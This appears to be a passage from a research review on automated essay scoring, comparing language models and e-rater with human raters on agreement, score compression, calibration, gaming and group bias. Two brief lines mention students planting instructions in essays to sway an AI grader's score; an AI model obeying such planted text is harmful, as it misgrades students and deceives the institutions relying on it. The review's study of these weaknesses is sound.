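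Both schemes could work if the exam board first measured each model's average gap on essays from the same grade and corrected for it, as Karjus and colleagues plan to do. People would probably also notice a planted instruction. But showing that the schemes are viable still requires a trial that measures how many errors people catch and how much time they save when they work with the machine's scores. The human scores that the trial would try to match are also imperfect, as Estonia's successful appeals show.

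### The same question in other settings

GPT-4o agreed much better with human raters on a Turkish writing task. *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (Aydın, Kışla and colleagues, 2025) used 590 emails by adults learning Turkish, who had 20 minutes to complain about a tour in at least 125 words. GPT-4o scored the emails from 0 to 10 with a six-part rubric and no examples. Its average was 6.2, against 6.1 for the human raters, and QWK was 0.72, which would meet the industry's usual threshold. But the two scores differed by more than 2.5 points on 15% of the emails. QWK rose to 0.76 when Aydın and colleagues removed the emails with gaps of four points or more, though removing the worst disagreements would improve agreement between any two scorers.

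Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*. Five models scored 67 student projects from a master's course in psychology at an Italian university. Each project was 2,500 to 3,000 words long and proposed an original way to improve people's well-being. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Mistral Small 3.1 all had QWKs between −0.04 and 0.02, which means no agreement beyond chance.

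*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (2026), by Mathew, Taher and colleagues, falls between these extremes. They tested three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) and three from Meta (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout). The essays came from two of the ASAP sets, written by American school students, and from DREsS, written by English learners at university. They used the models as supplied because they expect most teachers to do the same.

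*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper from April 2026, compared models with human raters on 1,244 essays by learners of English, drawn from a Cambridge corpus. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), in the journal *Assessing Writing*, did the same with 92 argumentative essays by Korean ninth-graders and gave the models several scored examples.

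In August 2026 Times Higher Education reported on another such study in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). In that study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), bioscientists at Cardiff and other universities had two versions of ChatGPT score 50 undergraduate bioscience essays on seven criteria, with four kinds of prompt. According to Cardiff University, the aim was to find out whether a model could help students judge the quality of their own work, a formative use that is less demanding than awarding grades.

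| Study | Writing | Sample | Model | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aydın and colleagues | Turkish, learners' emails | 590 | GPT-4o | QWK | 0.72 |
| *Comparing English Essay Scoring* | English, learners' essays | 1,244 | GPT-4o | Correlation | 0.58 |
| *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* | Argumentative essays by Korean ninth-graders | 92 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weighted kappa and intraclass correlation | "Moderate" |
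| Mathew and colleagues | English, learners at university | 1,917 | Best of six GPT and Llama models | QWK | 0.34 |
| Mathew and colleagues | English, American school essays | 3,352 | Six GPT and Llama models | QWK | Below 0.30 |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Italian, master's projects | 67 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4, Mistral Small 3.1 | QWK | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* | English, undergraduate bioscience | 50 | Two versions of ChatGPT | Largest gap between average scores | 16.1 points |

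The rows are not a ranking, since a correlation is usually higher than a QWK for the same scores.

### When agreement is high and when it is low

Much of the contrast between the Turkish and Italian results comes from how widely the students' ability varied. The learners of Turkish ranged from beginners to advanced speakers, and their human scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 on a 10-point scale. The Italian master's students all did well, averaging 26.3 out of 30 with a standard deviation of only 2.2. Telling a beginner from an advanced speaker is easy and raises QWK, but anyone would find it hard to tell a 26 from a 27. Gaggioli and colleagues could not check whether their two human raters managed to do so, because nobody had recorded which rater gave which score.

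The models did badly on the Italian projects even allowing for that. Giving all 67 projects the average human score would have produced a root mean squared error of about 2.2 points. The best model, DeepSeek, had an error of 2.4, and Claude had 3.6. The models' scores were also inconsistent. Each model scored every project three times, and the researchers compared the three rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical. For total scores it averaged 0.34 over the five models, and three random orderings would give about 0.33. Each model's scores for nearly all the projects fell within a range of two or three points, so small random changes in a score could change the order.

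Agreement also depends on the task. The Turkish rubric covered whether a short email served a familiar purpose in acceptable language. The Italian rubric included a proposal's feasibility and its relevance to well-being, and judging these takes knowledge of the course and of psychological practice. The five models barely agreed even with each other on feasibility and relevance, though they agreed somewhat on coherence and originality.

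However, models can disagree with human raters even when the essays cover a wide range and the human raters are reliable. On the American school essays, the two human raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, so unreliable human scoring cannot explain why all six models stayed below 0.30. Part of the problem was how the models used the scale. Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores on one of the two sets. QWK is the correlation reduced by differences in average and spread, so those differences must account for the drop from 0.57 to below 0.30. Correcting Llama 3's scores against a sample of human scores would raise its QWK somewhat, but its correlation of 0.57 is still well short of the human raters' QWK of 0.72.

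The effects of other conditions are less certain. Li and colleagues noticed higher agreement in studies that gave the model a detailed rubric and examples, and in studies that used standard public collections instead of classroom essays, but they caution that these are impressions, not results of a systematic analysis. Mathew and colleagues found that adding two scored essays to the prompt, or telling the model the student's grade level, sometimes helped a little, but not on every collection or for every model. Kucia and colleagues got a QWK of 0.60 from a Llama model on a newer set of American school essays, about twice what Mathew and colleagues found on the older sets, so agreement varies even between studies that test Llama on ASAP essays.

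Agreement between two models is poor evidence that either is right. Mathew and colleagues found that models from the same company often agreed with each other more closely than with the human raters. A school that used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini as its two raters might see few disagreements and wrongly conclude that the scores were sound.

### Why some studies find machines lenient and others harsh

ChatGPT's average score was higher than the human average in all but one condition of the Cardiff-led study, but models were harsh on grammar in the studies by Kucia and colleagues. Both findings can be right because whether a machine looks lenient depends on the model, what the rubric measures, the essays in the sample and the human raters it is compared with.

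Whether a language model scores higher or lower than human raters can depend on the choice of model alone. On the same Estonian grade 9 essays, with the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.66 points lower than the human raters and GPT-4.1 scored 1.71 points higher. The gap between the two models is about a fifth of the scale. On the Italian projects, Claude and Gemini scored more than 2.5 points too high, while Mistral scored 0.7 points too low.

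Models seem to score some qualities more generously than people do and others more strictly. All five models scored the Italian projects higher for coherence than the human raters did, by 0.24 to 1.58 points out of 10. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also gave an average of 6 out of 6 for relevance. Models tend to be stricter than people on grammar and spelling. In the emails with the largest gaps between human and GPT-4o scores, Aydın and colleagues found that GPT-4o took off more than the human raters for wrong word forms that did not obscure the meaning. It also tended to give zero to emails that missed the task, while people gave some credit.

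Mathew and colleagues found the same two tendencies when they read the American essays with the largest gaps between human and model scores. Models gave overly high scores to short, readable essays that addressed the question but hardly developed an argument. They gave overly low scores to long, well-argued essays with a few spelling mistakes, which the human raters had overlooked. All the essays with top human scores contained errors that a grammar checker could detect. The same model will therefore tend to look lenient in a sample of mostly short, weak essays and harsh in a sample of mostly strong essays with slips. In the Cardiff-led study, ChatGPT also marked good essays down and poor ones up, with a gap of up to 40 points on a single essay.

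The human raters also differ in severity, so the same machine can be lenient by one rater's standard and harsh by another's. Twenty people scored the Turkish emails, with one person scoring each email. Differences between these raters accounted for about a third of the variation in the gaps between GPT-4o's scores and theirs. GPT-4o scored only 0.09 points out of ten above the human raters overall, but its average gap varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of about one point. If a single severe rater had scored all 590 emails, the researchers might well have reported that GPT-4o was too lenient by a point or more.

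### Whether newer models agree more closely

GPT-4 usually matched human raters better than GPT-3.5 did in the studies that Li and colleagues collected, but the trend beyond that step is unclear. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. GPT-5 mini had smaller errors than GPT-4.1 on the American school essays but larger ones on the learners' essays. Llama 4 did worse than earlier Llama models on the American essays and better on the learners' essays. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout are not the largest models of their generations, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can do. In Estonia, GPT-4.1 had a larger error than the older GPT-4o in grade 9, and o4-mini, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o.

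Tests of more recent models had similar results. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with human raters at Durham University on structured physics questions, essays and scientific plots. In some tests the prompt included the correct solution, and in others a false one. They conclude in the September 2026 version that the validity of the models' scores depends strongly on the type of task. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash matched the human degree class on only about half of undergraduate psychology essays.

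Agreement depends partly on local convention, so a more capable model may not match human raters more closely. Estonian raters expect a certain standard from eighteen-year-olds, and a model can't infer it exactly from a rubric that describes the best work as "clear" and "rich". It needs scored examples from those raters, or a correction based on such examples. Better models should help most where human raters apply knowledge that the model lacks, as in the physics questions, and least where they apply an unwritten standard.

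## Why scores bunch in the middle and do not carry over between universities

A university considering a language model to score essays will probably look first at how the model did elsewhere. Corsi and colleagues tested whether results from one university hold at another. They used 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already scored out of 100 for students' degrees. Cambridge supplied exam essays, and the other two supplied coursework essays, research reports, case studies and other formats. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored every assignment zero-shot, at a temperature of 0.

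First, each model scored 153 of the assignments with 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three features. The prompt included either no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric. It included either nothing about past grades, the share of earlier work in each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their scores in the middle. It asked the model either to give a score straight away, to consider each criterion first, or to choose a degree class first.

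Each model had a different best prompt. Gemini's root mean squared error (RMSE) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Compared with no rubric, the full rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 points and made no measurable difference to GPT's or Claude's. Telling the models the share of work in each class cut Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a point. Warning them about bunching improved no model and made Claude slightly worse.

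Prompts that did well at one university often did badly at another. Correlations between pairs of universities' rankings of the 27 prompts ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, though chance probably explains part of this because only 27 of the assignments came from Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues therefore chose one prompt per model from the pooled results and used it on the other 608 assignments.

| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
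|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| Best QWK, single model | 0.609 (GPT) | 0.334 (Claude) | 0.409 (Claude) |
| Best QWK, models averaged | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| Same degree class as the human score, best model | 62% (Gemini) | 37% (Claude) | 57% (Gemini) |
| Lowest RMSE, single model | 7.3 (GPT) | 10.6 (Claude) | 6.7 (Gemini) |
| RMSE if every assignment got the university's average | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |

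Every QWK is below the industry's threshold of 0.70, and no model was best at every university. Of the three models, GPT agreed most closely with the human scores at Cambridge and least closely at Manchester Met. The last row shows the error of a baseline that ignores the work and gives everyone the same score. The comparison is fair because each chosen prompt told the model what share of work fell in each class. At Manchester Met the best model did only slightly better than this baseline, and at Nottingham Claude and GPT, each with an RMSE of 7.6, did worse.

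### Ten points become three

British universities award a First for 70 or more, an upper second for 60 to 69, a lower second for 50 to 59 and a Third for 40 to 49. The models' errors depended heavily on where in this range the human score fell.

| Human score | Average gap, machine minus human |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

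In score compression, weak work scores too high and strong work too low. All three models compressed their scores at all three universities, and the standard deviation of their scores was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human scores. Assignments ten points apart in the human scores were on average only 2.5 to 3 points apart in the models' scores. A First with a human score of 75 would typically get about 63 from the models, a middling upper second.

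A ten-point difference in human scores shrinks in the machine scores partly because the models use too little of the scale and partly because they rank the work differently from human raters. The slope of machine scores against human scores equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. For the three models' average, the rank correlation was 0.47 and the spread was a little under 0.6 of the human one, so the slope was about 0.27. If a model spread its scores as widely as the human raters did but ranked the work no better, a ten-point difference in human scores would still become a difference of fewer than five points on average.

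Errors in the human scores also make compression look worse than it is. Suppose the human scores have a reliability of 0.7. Assignments that scored ten points above average then have true scores only about seven points above average, because some of the ten points came from generous raters. A machine that predicted every true score perfectly would score these assignments about seven points above average, and so would appear to compress the scores. If reliability were 0.47, the lowest correlation that Dracup found on a psychology degree's compulsory units, the perfect machine would score them 4.7 points above average. The models score them only 2.5 to 3 points above average, so they do compress scores, but some of the 12-point gaps at the two ends come from errors in the human scores.

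Corsi and colleagues could not separate the two causes, because each assignment had only one human score, which staff had already moderated. Sunkavalli could, using older American school essays that two raters had scored independently. He sorted the essays by the first rater's score and measured the models against the second's, whose errors had not affected the sorting. Compression remained for all 11 models on two of the four essay sets, but it was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long stories.

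Earlier studies found that individual models bunched their scores together. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) had GPT-4 score 60 master's essays in political science from 1 to 7. Its average was 5.0 to 5.6 depending on the prompt, close to the teachers' 4.95, but its standard deviation was only 0.45 to 0.81, against the teachers' 1.47. Even the most elaborate of the four prompts, which included two reference papers and the expected distribution of grades, produced too narrow a spread. In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with eight instructors on 186 introductory psychology essays. Both versions were more lenient than the instructors on weak work and stricter on strong work.

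In the widest test, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. All 18 compressed the scale. Essays that human raters scored 6 received 4.0 on average, and those they scored 1 received 2.15. The models ranged from 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and neither size nor a newer release reliably helped. Rangel and Davalos suggest that compression is strongest at the extremes because the rubric gives the fewest points of reference there.

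The clearest contrary result comes from Durham, where Yeadon and colleagues found that unaided models scored 275 short physics essays more harshly than people did and spread their scores more widely. Adding scored examples to the prompt brought the models' average close to the human average and made their spread narrower than the human one, but their rankings of the essays still had almost no relation to the human scores. The examples seem to have shown the models where scores usually fall without helping them tell good essays from poor ones. Bunching is therefore common but not universal, and a prompt can cause it.

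### Why averaging several models barely helps

Universities reduce the error in human scoring by having a second person read the work, so an obvious remedy is to average several models. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose n models each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

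Variance of the average error = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If three models' errors were independent (ρ = 0), averaging their scores would cut the error variance to a third and the typical error by 42%. With ρ at 0.75, the variance falls only to 0.83σ² and the typical error by 9%. Even a thousand models would cut the typical error by only 13%, because the variance can never fall below ρσ².

The figure of 0.75 is roughly the correlation that Corsi and colleagues found between the errors of each pair of models (0.74 to 0.78) after removing the part of the errors that the human score predicts. The raw correlations were higher, at 0.90 to 0.93, which implies that averaging the three models would lower RMSE by only about 3%. The actual drop was close to that. Over all the test assignments, RMSE was 9.5 or 9.6 for the single models and 9.3 for their average. The raw correlations are higher partly because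 all three models compress the scale, and partly because an unfair human score counts as the same error for all three. Averaging the models removes neither of these shared errors.

All three models were wrong in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. They agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the human scores. Still, averaging their scores worked about as well as the best single model at every university, so a university would not have to guess which model would suit it.

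Rangel and Davalos also gained nothing from combining models. The median of their three best models' scores had a QWK of 0.594, compared with 0.604 for the best model alone. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which combining two models improved the results, but those two had opposite biases. In the university study, all three models scored too low on average and compressed the scale in the same way.

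### What correction can repair

On the 153 assignments used for choosing prompts, Claude scored 3.9 points too low on average. Adding 3.9 to its scores on the other 608 raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. The same kind of correction did not reliably improve Gemini's scores, which had little bias to begin with.

One way to correct compression is to stretch the scores away from their average until they vary as much as the human scores. At the three universities, this meant multiplying each score's distance from the average by between 1.4 and 2.1. Claude's QWK rose further, to 0.491, but its average error rose to 7.6, higher than with no correction.

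Stretching a model's scores away from their average enlarges its mistakes along with the real differences between assignments. Suppose the scores average 61 and an essay that deserves 75 gets 66, an error of nine points. Doubling the distance from 61 turns the 66 into 71 and cuts the error to four. But if an essay that deserves 62 gets 65, doubling turns the 65 into 69 and raises the error from three to seven. Most assignments are near the middle, so the average error rises.

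Let r be the correlation between machine and human scores and k the ratio of the machine's spread to the human spread. Once the averages match, the two measures are:

Average squared gap = σ²ₕ(1 + k² − 2rk)

QWK = 2rk / (1 + k²)

The average squared gap is smallest when k equals r, and QWK is highest when k equals 1, so only a machine with a perfect correlation can achieve both. With r at 0.47, stretching the scores to raise k from 0.58 to 1 lifts QWK from 0.41 to 0.47 but increases the typical error by 16%. The weighted average of the three models gave similar results. After correction for bias, stretching raised its QWK by 0.043 and its average error by 17%, from about 6.7 points to 7.9. A university that cares about awarding the right number of Firsts might accept the larger error. But stretching does not change the order of the students, so if the model has ranked them wrongly, Firsts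 can still go to the wrong people.

Rangel and Davalos report a much more successful correction. They combined the average score of the three best models with the essay's length to form a single scale, and used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score should begin on it. QWK on the remaining essays was 0.758, close to the 0.745 between human raters. They conclude that poor calibration limits zero-shot scoring, not the models' capacity.

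Rangel and Davalos's own comparisons suggest that most of the improvement came from word count, which was strongly correlated with the human scores and which the models weighted much less. Without length, the same correction reached only 0.621 with the three models and 0.538 with the best single model. The latter was worse than that model's uncorrected 0.575, and the share of essays with errors of two or more points rose from 7% to 20%. Length alone, with no model, reached 0.688. In the one fitted formula the paper prints, doubling an essay's length adds almost a whole point on the six-point scale, regardless of content. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions with consequences for students.

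### Why Cambridge's results did not predict Manchester's

The bunching of the models' scores in the middle may explain why their accuracy differed between universities. Their average error was 5.2 points at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Met. More than half of the Cambridge assignments had human scores in the 60s, where the models were most accurate. At Manchester Met, 64% had human scores outside the 60s, including 26% that were Firsts, for which the models' average score was 13.8 points too low.

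Corsi and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting the 3.1-point gap into the part due to each university's mix of classes and the part due to errors within each class. Giving the two universities the same mix removed only 0.4 points, or 12% of the gap. The other 2.7 points came from larger errors on work in the same class. For assignments in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The models were also less accurate within classes at Nottingham than at Cambridge, but the overall errors matched because more of Nottingham's work was in classes the models scored accurately.

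A university therefore could not have predicted its own results by adjusting another university's for the difference in their mix of grades. It is harder to say why the models were less accurate on comparable work. The type of assignment probably mattered somewhat. At Manchester Met, the average of the models' scores was 6 points too low for research reports and 1.4 points too low for coursework essays, although the size of the errors, ignoring direction, did not differ reliably between formats.

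The human scores may also have been less consistent at Manchester Met, which would lower the agreement of any scorer, human or machine. Corsi and colleagues had only one human score per assignment, so they could not test this. They instead compare the models with published correlations between British raters, which they put at 0.47 to 0.93. Each model on its own fell below that range at Manchester Met and Nottingham, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.46. But the published figures come from other courses, where the raters may have been more consistent. Low agreement at one university is therefore weaker evidence against the models than it seems, but still a good reason not to rely on their scores there.

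The models also relied more on the surface of the writing than the human raters did. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as word count, vocabulary, readability and spelling errors. The models' average score correlated reliably with 20 of them, while the human scores correlated reliably with only five: uncommon vocabulary, two readability formulas, grammar errors and spelling errors. The researchers then condensed the 33 features into six measures. Together with the university, these accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the models' average score and 11.1% of the variation in the human scores.

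Random error accounts for some of this contrast, since averaging three models removes some of it and a single human score contains a good deal. But for individual models the figure was still 32% to 37%. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.6, removing their random error would raise their figure from 11.1% to only 18.5%. However, surface features do not explain the gap between universities. At Cambridge, which had the best agreement, 27 of the 33 features correlated more strongly with the models' scores than with the human ones, and at Manchester Met, which had the worst, 29 did.

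Results can fail to carry over even between topics. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three models with instructors on 3,041 university answers about software. On average, DeepSeek scored answers on software architecture 1.16 points too low and answers on Spring Boot, a tool for building web services, 0.32 points too high, so a single correction for the whole course would have made one of the two worse. Rangel and Davalos's correction carried over better to new questions. When they fitted it on six essay questions and tested it on the seventh, the average QWK was 0.74. But on the question with the longest essays, the QWK was 0.63, below the best uncorrected model's 0.70, because essay length was related to the human scores differently there.

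### How far the university results reach

The three-university study covers one subject and only work that students volunteered. If weaker students were less willing to volunteer, the full year groups contain a larger share of the work that the models score worst. The prompts also gave the models the share of work in each class, and those shares would then be wrong for the full year groups.

Corsi and colleagues gave the models no examples or fine-tuning, to test them as most staff would use them. A model with good local examples might do better. The Durham physics essays are a reason not to expect this, but by learning from local scores, trained engines reach higher agreement than these models did.

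More specific criteria can also improve results. Baumartz and colleagues used 631 German responses in economics and medicine, which two to five people had scored on 103 criteria. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one of the human raters, agreement stayed the same or rose on 91 of the criteria. The team had tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so some of that success may be luck. But a narrow criterion leaves a model less room to bunch its scores than a scale of 0 to 100 does, and raters are more likely to agree on what it means.

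Newer models have already replaced those tested on the three universities' work. In a comparison by Rangel and Davalos, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached QWKs of 0.734 and 0.748 on school essays with no correction, well above the best open-weight model's 0.610. The two Claude models scored only 50 essays, so the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Both results are still above the 0.70 threshold, which none of the 18 open-weight models reached on the full 1,000 essays.

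## What machine scores reward, and which students gain or lose

A high QWK shows that a machine's scores are close to the raters' on a particular set of essays, but not that the machine responds to the qualities the raters were judging. Suppose a testing programme trains an engine on 100 essays that raters have scored for argument, with 50 strong essays getting a 5 and 50 weak ones getting a 3. Students who argue well usually write more, so 45 of the strong essays have 400 words and five have 200, while the numbers are reversed for the weak essays. An engine that uses only length predicts 4.8 for every long essay and 3.2 for every short one, which round to 5 and 3. It matches the raters on 90 essays, its average equals theirs, and its QWK is 0.80, so it meets the industry's thresholds for QWK and SMD.

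By the next year, students have heard that long essays do well. Of the 45 who would have written a short, weak essay, 30 repeat themselves to reach 400 words. Raters would still give these essays a 3, but the engine gives them a 5. The engine now matches the raters on only 60 essays, scores 0.6 standard deviations too high on average, and has a QWK of 0.20. The programme will discover this only if people score some of the new essays. Otherwise it sees only a rise in average scores, which looks like better teaching. The five students who made a strong case in 200 words get a 3 from the engine in both years.

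Real engines use more than length, but the same thing can happen with any feature that goes along with good writing without being part of it. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that supporters of automated scoring first justified it by how closely it matched human scores, and that this was not enough.

Comparing the scores with other evidence of the same skill is a more direct check. Researchers at ETS collected such evidence from about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who each wrote two essays for the GRE, a graduate admission test. The students also supplied undergraduate papers, their grades and their own accounts of how well they wrote. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports how the essay scores correlated with this evidence.

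| Other evidence of writing skill | One rater | Two raters | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate papers, scored by trained raters | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with their peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Accomplishments such as publishing an article | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

All the correlations are weak, partly because a timed essay and a term paper are different tasks. But a single rater's scores correlated more strongly with the quality of the students' papers than e-rater's did, so the raters had probably noticed something about the writing that e-rater's scores did not capture. Adding e-rater's scores to one rater's still helped, raising the correlation with the papers from 0.31 to 0.33.

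### Essays written to mislead the machine

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited writing experts to try to trick e-rater into giving essays the wrong score. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment specialists. The researchers described to them how e-rater worked, including the cue words it used, and asked them to write two essays on each of two GRE topics, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. E-rater and two trained raters who did not know what each writer intended each scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6.

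The writers expected 30 of the essays to score too high, and 26 of them did. Eight of those 26 got at least two points more from e-rater than from the raters. Of the 24 essays that the writers expected to score too low, only ten did, and none by more than two points. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 with one rater's and 0.37 with the other's. E-rater was within a point of a rater about 65% of the time on these essays, compared with 93% on ordinary GRE essays.

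The most successful trick against e-rater was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Repeating one paragraph with a new first sentence and a few changed words also worked well. Other writers rambled or reasoned badly while using complex sentences and the vocabulary of the topic. Because the writers were experts who knew how the engine worked, the experiment shows how far a determined writer could push the scores, not how often students would. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately as the sole scorer in a high-stakes test.

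ETS responded with filters that send an essay to human raters if it shares very little vocabulary with the question or repeats the same words and paragraphs. When ETS began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008, it also kept a human rater for every essay. If e-rater's rounded score differs from the rater's, a second person reads the essay. The student's score comes only from the human raters.

Wendler and Bridgeman describe a test of this arrangement on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. The researchers scored the essays from one occasion by several methods and used each result to predict the person's total on the other occasion, which came from at least four human ratings. The prediction was within half a point for 72.9% of people with one rater per essay, 75.5% with one rater checked by e-rater, and 76.6% with two raters. Averaging one rater's score with e-rater's did best,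 at 77.7%, so ETS gave up a little accuracy by keeping the machine's score out of the total.

Perelman went further with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that engines count. He reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that these essays could get a high score from any of several engines. In 2018 the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described an addition to e-rater that flags BABEL essays. This protects against one program's output, but students in an exam are more likely to reproduce memorised passages, which may be fluent and grammatical but have little to do with the question.

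### What language models reward

Rangel and Davalos found that language models seem to give length less weight than human raters do. This may be why models overrated short, readable essays in a study by Mathew and colleagues, where the essays that human raters scored higher were much longer but hardly differed in readability. Padding an essay may therefore raise its score less with a language model than with a trained engine. But students can influence a language model's score by planting instructions in an essay.

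Different models may also emphasise different qualities when given the same rubric. Mathew and colleagues counted the qualities that models praised in their comments on one set of essays. About 60% of GPT-4.1's praise concerned ideas, while about half of Llama 2's concerned style. These comments are only indirect evidence of what determined the scores. Corsi and colleagues found more direct evidence in the university assignments, where machine scores followed surface features of the writing more closely than human scores did.

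Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects machine scores when the content stays the same. They wrote 20 good answers in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models scored every version from 1 to 10. The rewritten essays lost points even though the prompt told the models to judge only content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or non-standard English.

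| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, the changes made little difference. The largest statistically significant loss was 0.40 points, for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias increases as scoring becomes more subjective. Another explanation is that style is harder to separate from content in an essay, where a casual paraphrase can lose some of the original argument's precision. Each question had only one human score, not one for each version, so the experiment can't show whether people given the same instructions would have ignored the style. The essays were the researchers' own, not students'. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a prompt instruction to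 remove a bias.

### How to test for a difference between groups

If a machine rewards a feature that is more common in one group of students, that group may gain or lose. The usual test is to calculate the SMD separately for each group. The framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer sets a limit of 0.10 for any one group, stricter than the usual 0.15. Separate tests are necessary because errors in different groups can cancel. If a machine scores 90% of students 0.05 standard deviations too high and the other 10% 0.45 too low, the overall SMD is zero.

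Researchers also use regression to measure how much of the variation in a machine's errors is related to group membership. They have three measures for this. Overall score accuracy is based on the size of the errors, and overall score difference is based on whether the scores are too high or too low. Conditional score difference is like overall score difference, but compares students whose essays got the same human score.

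In 2012 Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared e-rater with human raters on GRE essays by gender, ethnicity and country. Each test-taker wrote one essay giving an opinion on an issue and another criticising an argument. On the issue essays, most groups had nearly the same average from e-rater as from the raters. The main exception was test-takers from mainland China, who averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from the raters. A later study by Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, which Wendler and Bridgeman include, used essays from 2009 and 2010 and found an even larger gap relative to the spread of scores. These are some of its results for the issue essays, with a positive standardised mean difference (SMD) where e-rater scored higher.

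| Group | Human average | e-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

Only the result for China exceeds the 0.10 limit, and it does so by a wide margin. First language is unlikely to explain it, because people in Taiwan share a language with people in mainland China. Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching schools in China encouraged students to memorise long passages of general, grammatical text. Raters mark such text down when it is off the topic, but e-rater could not recognise it. The smaller gap on the argument essays, where general text is harder to fit in, supports their explanation.

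Ramineni and colleagues found that the issue essays from China were longer than average and had more sophisticated vocabulary, but also more language errors. After experts rescored 90 of the essays with the largest gaps between human and e-rater scores, the researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient on errors and gave too much credit for length. They also noticed that raters seemed to apply rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might give no more than a 3 to any essay whose errors obscure its meaning, but in a weighted sum, enough extra length can make up for any number of errors.

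In the 2012 study, African American test-takers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters on the argument essays. Ramineni and colleagues also found that the gap for this group exceeded the acceptable limit. If ETS had averaged e-rater's score with a human rater's, an African American test-taker would typically have lost about 0.1 points on an argument essay, and a test-taker from mainland China would have gained over 0.2 on an issue essay. These shifts are a strong argument for keeping e-rater's score out of the total, even though averaging gave the most accurate predictions overall.

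### Writers using a second language

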